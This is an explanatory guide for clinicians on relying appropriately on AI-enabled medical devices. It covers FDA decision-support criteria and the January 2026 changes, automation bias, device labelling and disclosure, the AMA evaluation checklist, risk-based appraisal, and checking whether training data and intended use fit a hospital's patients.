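# What clinicians need to know about AI medical devices to rely on them appropriately

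## AI medical devices and the meaning of appropriate reliance

An AI-enabled medical device has at least one function that depends on an AI model, which is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has worked out from examples. This is roughly the definition in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of these devices are software alone. They analyse scans, heart tracings or other measurements and report a finding, score or warning to a clinician, who decides what to do about it. The first came to market in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices grew from 950 entries in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025) to about 1,450 by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology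 and neurology.

Appropriate reliance on an AI medical device means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is hard to apply because clinicians at the bedside do not know whether a given output is right, and they usually cannot see how the device arrived at it.

### What goes in, what comes out, and why the middle is opaque

Tempus ECG-Low EF, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and flags it if it suggests an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat, and a low value is a sign of a failing heart. Clinicians normally measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

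To train a model of this kind, developers collect ECGs from patients whose ejection fraction has already been measured. These cases are the training data, and the measured value is the reference standard, the finding that counts as the correct answer. The model starts with arbitrary settings, so its first outputs are worthless. A training program compares each output with the reference standard and adjusts the settings, of which there may be millions, in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the training data, usually many times. Tempus used 930,689 ECGs, according to *Tempus ECG-Low EF* (2025), a summary of the clearance by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

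The developers then lock the settings and run the model on separate cases, called test data, because a model with enough settings can largely memorise its training cases and score very well on them without learning anything that applies to new patients. Tempus tested its device on independent data from four clinical sites in different parts of the United States. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, was 86%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the device clears, was 83%. So among 100 patients with a low ejection fraction the device would miss about 14, and among 100 patients without one it would flag about 17.

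A clinician holding a flagged ECG most wants to know how likely this patient is to have the condition, and neither figure gives that probability. It is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested and on the operating threshold. Models like this one typically compute a score, and the device raises its flag when the score is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms.

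All of these numbers hold for the device's intended use, which is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the maker obtained authorisation. Anumana's competing product has the same target of 40% or less, and it is indicated only for adults at risk for heart failure (Innolitics, *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*, 2025). Running it on every healthy 25-year-old at a sports medical is outside its intended use, so the published accuracy no longer applies.

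An imaging device, such as software that looks for lung nodules on a CT scan, takes in the scan's grid of brightness values and marks the image, perhaps with a size and a level of suspicion for each mark. Training works the same way, except that the reference standard is often the opinion of a panel of radiologists, or a biopsy where there was one. If the panel overlooked a nodule, the model is trained as if none were there.

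Users cannot look up the basis for a trained model's output as they can with some older image software, which computes a quantity that a person chose and can define. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates the fractal dimension of a skin lesion, a measure of how irregular it is. A sceptical dermatologist could read about fractal dimension and judge whether it ought to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. A trained model's output comes instead from all of its settings at once, and none of them stands for anything a clinician would recognise. Its developers can print every setting and still be unable to explain a particular flag in clinical terms.

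The two devices are about equally opaque in this sense, but the nodule software's output is easier to check by eye. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked and judge whether a nodule is there. A cardiologist who looks again at a flagged ECG will often find nothing to judge, because low ejection fraction has no dependable signature that people can see in the tracing, which is the reason for having the device. The cardiologist has to check the result against an echocardiogram or what they know about the patient.

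### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a clinician's attitude about how likely a device is to be right, while reliance is what the clinician does with its output. Either can easily occur without the other. A junior doctor may doubt a stroke alert but follow it because no radiologist is free, and a senior colleague may think highly of a tool but never use it. Trustworthiness is a property of the device. It depends on whether the device performs as its maker claims for the patients and setting at hand, regardless of anyone's opinion of it.

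A hospital has to measure trust, reliance and trustworthiness separately. It can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of accepted and overridden outputs, but evidence of trustworthiness requires comparing the device's outputs with a reference standard. A persuasive training session from the vendor can raise trust and reliance without making the device more accurate. Getting clinicians to trust the AI is therefore a poor goal on its own, because whether more trust is an improvement depends on how good the device is and which of its outputs clinicians then accept.

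Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a device gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 85. Two clinicians each work through the same cases with it.

| Device's advice | Clinician's response | Result | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct | 80 | 80 |
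| Right | Overrides | Error (under-reliance) | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Error (over-reliance) | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Correct | 5 | 12 |

Clinician A reviews all 100 cases and makes 15 errors, 5 from rejecting good advice and 10 from accepting bad advice. Accepting every answer from the device without reviewing the cases would also have produced 15 errors. Clinician B makes 8 errors. B is no better than A at recognising good advice, since both accept 80 of the 85 right answers. B makes fewer errors only because B accepts 3 of the 15 wrong answers, compared with A's 10.

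With a yes-or-no answer, every override flips the result, so a clinician's overrides reduce errors by the number of wrong answers overridden minus the number of right answers overridden. For A that is 5 − 5 = 0. For B it is 12 − 5 = 7, which reduces the device's 15 errors to 8. Overriding therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are of wrong advice. The rate of agreement does not show this difference between A and B. A agrees with the device in 90 cases and B in 83, so a manager who read high agreement as a sign of good use would wrongly rank A above B.

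The example is simpler than clinical practice in a few ways. It counts all errors equally, though missing a brain haemorrhage is more serious than ordering an unnecessary scan. When there are more than two possible answers, a clinician who overrides a wrong one may still choose another wrong one. The example also omits how A and B would have performed without the device. If A would have made 25 errors alone, the device has helped A considerably, even though A has not improved on the device's own results.

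It also assumes that B has some way to tell which answers are wrong. B might have seen that the tracing was poor, know something about the patient that the device was never given, or be able to check the output directly, as the radiologist can. Otherwise B can only guess when to override, and because the device is right 85% of the time, most of those overrides will turn correct answers into errors.

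The established name for the over-reliance row is automation bias. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which software the agency regulates, defines it as the tendency of people to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The agency separates errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt came. Errors of omission are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. If the nodule software marks nothing and the radiologist therefore moves on more quickly, the radiologist has relied on it. The FDA adds that time pressure worsens the bias because the user cannot properly consider other information. Researchers have since measured over-reliance among clinicians in experiments.

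### Which software is a regulated device in the United States

Whether a clinician can check a recommendation also decides, in part, whether the FDA regulates the software that makes it. Software counts as a medical device, broadly, when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of that definition, among them administrative software, general wellness software, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Under the text of the statute on govinfo, the US government's publication site, it escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions together:

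1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
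4. It enables that professional to review independently the basis for the recommendations, the intention being that the professional does not rely primarily on them to decide about an individual patient.

Both products described above are devices under the first criterion, however much they explain to the user, because one analyses an image and the other an ECG waveform. The FDA reads the criterion broadly. It treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor also count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if it only recommends follow-up testing. Software that works from a radiologist's written report of a scan, without analysing the scan itself, is not a device under this criterion.

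For software that meets the first three criteria, the outcome depends on the fourth. The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, intended user and intended patients; identify the inputs and how good they need to be; and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the data, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients resemble their own, and the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance is untested or uneven. The output for each patient should also show what was missing or unexpected in the inputs. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because, the FDA reasons, the clinician will not have time to review this information.

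One of the FDA's worked examples comes close to falling outside the device category. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the clinician to consider. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the labelling identifies the purpose, users and patients. The FDA still classes the software as a device, despite the large training set, because the clinician lacks important information about it. The clinician cannot tell which items from the record the software considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The output also omits the key variables behind it.

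The software that the FDA regulates is often, perhaps unexpectedly, the software whose reasoning clinicians cannot inspect, because it falls to the FDA partly on the grounds that its users cannot check it. The agency has not reviewed the accuracy of exempt software, and the law leaves clinicians to examine the basis of each recommendation. It has reviewed the accuracy of devices, though how closely varies. The Congressional Research Service reports that most AI-enabled devices are in the moderate-risk class and reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and performance testing. That is real scrutiny, but it does not amount to a trial showing that patients do better.

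### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria are set by statute and remain the same, but the agency changed how it interprets them and, in one place, its willingness to enforce that interpretation.

In 2022 the FDA held that exempt software must offer a list of options. A program that named one drug or diagnosis was a device, which pushed developers to add alternatives that no sensible clinician would choose. Now, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* states that software with a single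 recommendation can now count as non-device software. Lawyers at Covington say that the FDA has kept its interpretation and only stopped enforcing it in these cases. The guidance supports Covington's reading, since under its wording a specific output still "fails Criterion 3". Clinicians will see little difference day to day, but the FDA can withdraw a policy of not enforcing more easily than an exemption.

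Some risk scores also receive lighter oversight. The FDA's example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. The same software would face full oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if the developer added genetic data without established relevance. An alarm for sepsis or stroke also remains a device, even when it uses only information from the patient's record.

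The FDA moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, which Covington thinks makes no difference in practice. The agency also now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. Cooley's lawyers complain that it still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. It is fair to call that thin support for a rule about doctors, but better evidence than the FDA cited now supports the concern.

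Some of the gaps in the revision matter more than the edits. The FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is time-critical. It also presented the revision as being about AI but, as Covington points out, did not address how an AI product could meet the criteria. It does not explain what a clinician would need in order to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation from a model with millions of settings. The list of disclosures under the fourth criterion suggests that good information about data, validation and key variables might be enough, without an explanation of the model's inner workings, but the FDA has not said so directly.

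### AI scribes and generative AI

One kind of AI that clinicians are likely to meet outside the device rules is the scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Scribes use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which composes new text or images instead of choosing among fixed outputs. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported on the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024 and named writing clinical notes as a use the agency does not regulate. The statutory exclusions for administrative support and patient records support this reading, but the records exclusion does not cover software that interprets or analyses records for diagnosis or treatment. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly says that a tool that only transcribes is probably outside FDA oversight, while one that suggests diagnoses or treatments could be a device.

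A single product can have both regulated and unregulated functions. Congress told the FDA to regulate only the device functions of such a product, so a software update that adds diagnostic suggestions to a scribe may also add a regulated function. The January guidance added an intermediate case. Under enforcement discretion, software may turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation if a professional reviews and finalises the draft and the software does not analyse the image. Covington still finds it unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools. The four outcomes apply to scribes regardless of their legal status, so a clinician who signs a draft note with an invented allergy has accepted wrong advice whether or not the scribe is a regulated device.

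In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

UpDoc, an app that guides adults with type 2 diabetes through insulin adjustments, obtained FDA clearance on 23 December 2025, and in June 2026 the company announced that the app uses patient-facing large language models (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app never mentions a language model. It refers to a "Conversation Service" and describes insulin instructions that the software computes from a treatment plan set by the patient's clinician. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm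 sets the dose.

The two claims are probably compatible. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, uses a working definition that covers devices in which generative AI is integral. The agency may regard UpDoc's language model as an interface to a dose calculator, but it has not explained its count, so this is a guess. Either way, clinicians can conclude little from the UpDoc clearance. Its summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and rests on software documentation and usability testing, so it offers no support for letting a language model choose a dose.

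Availability is not a reliable sign of authorisation either. Innolitics reports that Limbic's Unpacked, a generative AI therapy tool, is on the US market without FDA authorisation through a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data first and apply for authorisation afterwards. Several other generative products, including two that draft reports from chest X-rays, have the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's work with a developer but does not permit sale. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. It had drawn hundreds of comments by November, when Reuter (2026) described them in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, but the FDA had not yet issued the policy itself.

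## Finding the information and seeing what is missing

A clinician who cannot inspect how a device reaches its output can still learn what the maker intends it for, which patients' data it was trained on, how often it was wrong in testing and when not to use it. But makers spread this information over several documents and often leave parts of it out.

### What clinicians ask for

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. The clinicians all worked in Dutch academic or specialist hospitals and had already encountered AI tools. The researchers asked what clinicians should know before acting on a prediction, then showed all the participants three descriptions of the same model. One was a model card, a one- or two-page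 summary in a format Google devised mainly for developers. Another used Model Facts, a version for clinicians that borrows from the fact boxes summarising a drug's benefits and risks. The third was a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they report a prediction model in a journal.

Four themes came out of the interviews. Clinicians wanted a description of the patients whose data were used to develop the model, so that they could judge whether their own patient was similar. They wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients there were, whom the developers had excluded and how the cases were distributed across categories. One clinician wondered whether a model trained only on N1 cases would suit a patient at N2. These stages describe how far a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes.

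Interviewees also wanted performance figures that would help them make decisions. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. The AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a clinician uses one threshold at a time. One interviewee pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be bad if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question. Interviewees found sensitivity, specificity and counts of false positives easier to use. They also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on, which is harder to provide because it depends on what the clinician would do next.

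The third theme was warnings. The AI experts thought that developers write the "limitations" part of these documents too vaguely, and one explained that a developer without much clinical background cannot easily tell which limitations are critical. Some experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this. One objected that some people in their 60s function like people over 70, so the clinician should decide whom the model fits. The clinician may be right about the patient, but that does not show that the model is accurate for such patients if nobody has tested it on them.

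The last theme was access. Participants wanted the information inside the software, with a short summary at the top and more detail available, because most clinicians will not have time to read up on a model.

Misunderstanding a tool's purpose can cause harm. Mingels and colleagues describe INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in people who have completed curative treatment for breast cancer. It has also been used in work on choosing the primary treatment, which it was not designed for, and its recommendations there were inadequate. One sentence stating the intended patients, read in time, would have prevented this.

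None of the three formats satisfied the participants by itself. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least. But Model Facts did not give the number of patients, the exclusions or the balance of cases. The TRIPOD-AI checklist included all of these, but some clinicians found its language too technical.

The study was small, and it recorded clinicians' preferences without testing whether better information led to fewer errors. Of 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the busiest clinicians are probably missing. All participants saw the formats in the same order. Clinicians may also not know everything they should ask for. Several treated a large training set as a sign of quality, though even a very large one can contain hardly any patients like the one being treated. None of the four themes covers software updates, which can change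 a device after a hospital has reviewed the information about it.

### Where to look, in order

The first document to consult is the instructions for use, where the manufacturer states the device's intended use, exclusions and warnings. The instructions should match the version the hospital has installed. Clinicians can check this by comparing unique device identifiers, the codes that identify products. US rules require a new identifier for each new version or model, so if the one on the document differs from the one in the software, the document may not describe what is installed.

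The next place to look is the public authorisation summary, which the FDA publishes for most authorisation decisions and which includes the evidence it relied on. Makers can keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary. In the 510(k) route, they may instead file a "510(k) statement", which commits them to supplying the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. A clinical lead who finds no summary should therefore ask the maker in writing before concluding that the information does not exist. Summaries can also lack detail, as the one for UpDoc's insulin app did.

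A model card, if the device has one, is the quickest document to read and the easiest to compare across products. The FDA does not require model cards, but its January 2025 draft guidance includes a template and a completed example for an ECG device. The agency says model cards can increase users' understanding and trust, though more trust helps only if the device is reliable. A missing card matters little if the manufacturer gives the same facts elsewhere.

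Published studies may supply information that makers are not required to publish, such as results from hospitals that had no part in developing the device. Readers should check that the study used the same version and operating threshold as their own device, because results from an earlier version or another threshold are for a different test. They should also check who ran and paid for the study.

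Clinicians can then ask the maker in writing about anything still missing. The maker may never have measured it, may have measured it and disliked the result, may consider it confidential, or may have followed a template with no space for it. The document doesn't show which, so it is a mistake to assume the most charitable explanation. "Have you measured sensitivity in patients over 80, and if so what was it, in how many patients?" is a better question than "Does it work in older people?", because the maker can't answer it with just a yes.

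### What makers have to disclose, and what they only should

The FDA's draft contains the most detailed US list of what belongs in the labelling of an AI-enabled device. The maker would supply:

- a statement that the device uses AI, how the AI serves the intended use, and how much of the task it automates;
- the inputs, including compatible equipment, how staff should prepare the data and what happens if an input is missing;
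- what the output means and how to use it, with a broad description of the type of model;
- the sources, sites, size and demographic make-up of the development data, and how the developers set the reference standard;
- the same kind of account of the test data, with the study's main endpoints and the performance criteria set in advance;
- performance with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, site and equipment, and for each operating threshold that users can select;
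- known limitations, including those too minor to count as formal warnings;
- instructions for installing, configuring and, where necessary, monitoring the device, including how a user can tell which threshold is active.

Some of these items affect patients even though they look like paperwork. The FDA notes in its discussion of installation that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field called "sex" when one means sex at birth and the other means self-reported sex. The software would run on the wrong input without reporting an error. For limitations, the FDA gives the example of a training set with only a few cases of a rare presentation, which a clinician would want to know about when the device suggests that diagnosis.

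The request for confidence intervals matters most for small groups. Suppose a device flags 18 of 20 patients with the condition in some subgroup. Its sensitivity there is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. If it flags 1,800 of 2,000, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 89% to 91%. A clinician who sees only "90%" on the label can't tell how precise the estimate is.

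All of this is advice. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means suggested or recommended, but not required, although the general rule that labelling must give adequate directions for use is binding. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finalising the draft on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority of two lists of planned guidance. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so anyone who means to quote the draft to a vendor should check its current status first. The two main US device makers' associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, want changes to it. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), they object that the draft takes a one-size-fits-all approach designed for complex AI and makes no provision for simpler systems. The burden on makers of simple software is a fair concern, but clinicians need to know the intended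 patients and the error rates however simple the model is.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to supply detailed instructions for use. These must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, cybersecurity, risks, performance for particular groups, data sets, planned changes and arrangements for human control. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, so a hospital should confirm the date before it treats the duty as enforceable. The EU's older device rules already require instructions for use for most devices, but not this detail about AI.

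The nearest binding US counterpart applies to developers of certified electronic record systems, not to device makers. Since January 2025, a 2024 rule from the US health department has required these developers to show users "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. The attributes cover much the same information: intended use, uses to avoid, training data, outside validation, performance and upkeep. Because the duty is the record developer's, the fields may be empty for a device that a hospital buys separately and connects to the record. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals that rely on these fields should ask their record vendor whether it will keep filling them in.

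Even a complete document can be hard to use. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find information in the instructions that the AI Act requires. The study gave 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers the titles of 12 sections, based on the Act's list. Each participant then saw two of 24 questions that a user might ask and picked the section they thought most likely to hold each answer. The most popular section drew 71% of responses for the questions about protection against intruders and human oversight, 44% for the question about which patients the device is not recommended for, and 19% for the one about the clinical characteristics that the AI takes into account. No section drew more than half of the responses for 15 of the 24 questions.

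Participants saw only headings, with no text beneath them, so people would probably find information more easily in a real document with an index. Still, the questions on which participants' choices of heading varied most include some that matter at the bedside. Searching the file for "excluded", "not recommended" or "contraindication" is likely to be quicker than using the table of contents.

Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of AI radiology products certified in Europe in 2024 and found serious gaps, including in information about training data. Certification evidently does not guarantee that clinicians can find out what data a model was trained on.

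### The AMA's five domains as a checklist

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has turned these concerns into a framework that needs no technical training. Its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026), written with physicians from a group of 21 specialty societies, has five domains. For each, it lists what to find out and which signs call for more questions.

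| Domain | What to establish | Signs that call for more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use and user | Function, setting, intended user and regulatory status; whether the output informs an action or automates it | A vague user, such as "clinicians in the ambulatory setting"; no exclusions |
| Training and validation data | Sources, patient mix and reference standard | "Validated" with no account of how; no count of unique patients |
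| Risks and mitigation | When not to use the tool; security and privacy policies; who reviews outputs | "No notable biases" without subgroup results; no known failure modes |
| Effectiveness and performance | Metrics that suit the purpose; real-world or prospective tests; comparison with current care | One headline figure; only retrospective results |
| Workflow and monitoring | Fit with existing systems; who monitors performance; how the maker handles updates | No plan for updates, downtime or monitoring |

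The figures in the clearance summary for Tempus ECG-Low EF give a reader only part of the information needed. The counts of training ECGs and test sites fill part of the second row, and the sensitivity and specificity fill part of the fourth. One patient can contribute many training ECGs, so the number of unique patients could be much smaller. A clinical lead would also want the age and sex of the test patients, the confidence intervals and the name of the person who will be notified of updates.

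To interpret the regulatory status in the first row, clinicians need to know which regulatory route the product took. The AMA describes a device cleared through the 510(k) route as likely safe, but tells physicians to do careful checks of their own because the FDA does not always require clinical testing. Some low- and moderate-risk devices are exempt even from 510(k) review, so a vendor can truthfully call a product "FDA-regulated" when the FDA has not examined it before sale.

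Intended use can be narrower than the product's name suggests. The guide gives the example of radiology triage software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Stand-alone products of this type move a suspicious scan up the radiologist's list and send alerts, but by definition they do not mark the image. A doctor who takes the absence of an alert to mean the scan is negative is using the software for diagnosis, when it is intended only to prioritize scans.

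The checklist shows a hospital what information is missing, but the AMA sets no passing score and says it does not define what risk is appropriate in a given setting. Whether the hospital should go ahead with the device despite the gaps depends on the harm a wrong output could do.

### How much checking a device deserves

A hospital with dozens of AI products cannot examine all of them to the same depth. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has a grid that helps a hospital choose which ones to examine most closely. One axis is what the software does and how independently it does it, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output.

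*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, from the law firm Crowell, sets out four positions on the activity axis. The lowest is information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. The second is information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The third is software that acts under a professional's supervision, and the fourth is software that acts alone. According to lawyers at WSGR, software that takes actions is not automatically in the highest-risk category, because the risk also depends on how bad a wrong action would be and how much professional oversight there is.

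The FDA wrote the grid for generative devices and presents it for discussion, not as policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would need, or how the regions match the existing device classes. But the grid's two questions make sense for any AI device, and a hospital can use them to decide how to divide its effort among devices without waiting for the FDA.

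The ECG device shows why a hospital has to place a product on the grid according to local practice. If a flag leads to an echocardiogram and an unflagged ECG changes nothing, a false alarm causes an unnecessary scan, and a missed patient is no worse off than before the hospital bought the device. But if a hospital starts canceling echocardiograms when the device raises no flag, a missed patient loses a scan that would have found the failing heart. A wrong output from the same software is much more serious in the second hospital, which should ask much more about sensitivity and about the patients the device misses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about patient-facing tools. The Chamber wants the FDA to weigh the harm of sending people to care needlessly as well as the harm of failing to send them.

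How independently a device acts also depends on what staff do. If the supervisor approves everything, a device that is officially supervised is effectively acting alone.

One reasonable scheme has three levels of checking. For a low-consequence informational tool, the clinical lead reads the instructions and the authorisation summary, fills in the AMA checklist and tells colleagues what information is missing. For a tool that guides treatment or investigation, the lead should also find at least one study in comparable patients and get written answers from the maker on every gap that could change a decision. Where a wrong output could cause serious harm before anyone notices, as with software that gives patients insulin doses, the hospital should also test the device locally and treat an unanswered question about safety as a reason not to buy it. The FDA has not endorsed any such scheme, and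 hospitals may well set the levels differently.

### Who should do the appraisal

All this takes time that clinicians would otherwise spend on patients, and their organisations have begun to say that clinicians should not have to do it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were responding to an FDA discussion paper that drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after sale, hospitals and medical groups saw a need for monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it, MedTech Dive reported.

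Manufacturers have mostly argued about a related question, how much more the FDA should require of them. In the monitoring consultation, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which do not change on their own, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale. Industry groups also argued that existing quality rules oblige companies to handle complaints, control faulty products and learn from feedback, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. RAPS reported after the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting that AdvaMed maintains the agency has sufficient powers over generative AI before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its pathways.

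The argument about locked models is weak because the patients, scanners and habits around a locked model change, and its accuracy can change with them. Complaint handling is also a poor way to find errors that nobody notices, such as when an ECG device fails to flag a patient who then never has an echocardiogram.

The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and health systems, wants the FDA, when judging the consequences of a wrong output, to consider whether a human reviews the output before clinical action is taken and how qualified that reviewer is. This is sensible to a point, since a competent reviewer does catch errors. But if the FDA asks less of a maker because a doctor will check the output, the safety case depends partly on that doctor, who may have 40 other outputs to check and no way to check this one. Provider groups have good reason to resist that arrangement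 unless the maker has shown that clinicians can catch the errors.

The claim that developers are best placed is about half right. Only the developer has the training data, the full test results and the ability to rerun the model, so only the developer can show that the device works as described for its intended patients. But the developer does not know which scanner the hospital uses, how its patients differ from those in the test, or whether anyone will be free to answer an alert at 3 a.m. The AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues similarly said that they could not define a model's biases and warnings with only their background as developers. Even if a regulator made the developer legally accountable for every failure, the hospital would still have to decide whether to use the device.

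A hospital committee should do the work that is the same for every user. Before purchase, it collects the documents, confirms the regulatory route, has specialists review privacy and security, and places the product on the risk grid. It should also write the maker's duties into the contract, especially the duties to answer questions and announce updates in advance. Clinicians need seats on the committee, because managers alone could easily overlook information about under-represented patients. In the survey by Spagnolli and colleagues, health professionals ranked this information second of the 24 items, while managers ranked it tenth. The exact ranks mean little, because only about ten professionals rated each item and the managers did not necessarily work in hospitals.

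The clinical lead for the service reads the instructions and the summary in full, compares the test patients with the department's own, and follows up on any missing information. The lead then writes one page for colleagues and keeps it up to date. The page should give the intended use, the patients the device should not be used for, the error rates at the threshold in use, the known weaknesses, and the person to tell when something looks wrong.

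Bedside clinicians cannot appraise a device during a consultation, and nobody should expect them to. They need to know what is on that page and be able to open it from the screen where the output appears. They are responsible for noticing when the page does not cover their patient or when the tracing or scan is too poor to use, and for reporting outputs that turn out to be wrong.

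## Checking whether the training and test data fit your patients

INFLUENCE is a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes, or appear in the other breast, within five years of curative surgery. The estimate helps a woman and her doctor decide how often she needs check-ups. In a review of decision tools, researchers misapplied INFLUENCE to the choice of primary treatment. Mingels and colleagues do not report that any patient was harmed.

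Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues (2024), in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, built the latest version of the model from the records of women who had already had surgery. For most of these women, the inputs include the tumour size and lymph node status that the pathologist found after the operation. A doctor choosing the first treatment does not have those results yet.

A less obvious problem is that doctors do not assign treatment at random. Suppose they give radiotherapy mainly to women at high risk, and it cuts these women's risk of recurrence from 10% to 4%. Women at low risk go without it, and 3% of them have a recurrence. If the records omit what doctors used to judge risk, a model trained on those records will predict slightly more recurrences for women who have radiotherapy. That pattern is real, so the model will pass a test on new patients whose doctors choose treatment in the same way.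 But if a doctor enters a high-risk woman's details twice, once with radiotherapy and once without, the predicted risk will be lower without it, and the doctor might withhold treatment she needs.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) argues that many published cancer care models could do harm when they guide treatment, even though they proved accurate in validation studies, and that the usual validation guidelines do not prevent this. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls such gaps "causal blind spots". The developers of INFLUENCE 3.0 state that it is not for treatment decisions because treatment was not assigned at random.

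### Intended use

Checking the intended use therefore means comparing both the patient and the clinical decision with those the device was designed for. A woman can resemble the training patients in every recorded respect and still get a misleading answer because her doctor is using the device for a different decision.

Clinicians can practise these checks on the completed example in the FDA's draft guidance, a public summary for an invented ECG device. The software analyses a 10-second, 12-lead ECG and reports whether the patient is likely to have "Disease X", defined as a left ventricular wall at least 15 mm thick on an echocardiogram. The device is a screening aid for patients over 22. A positive result suggests further evaluation, but a negative result should not rule it out for a patient at high risk. A hospital that cancelled echocardiograms for high-risk patients after a negative result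 would be outside the intended use, even if its patients closely matched the training and test data.

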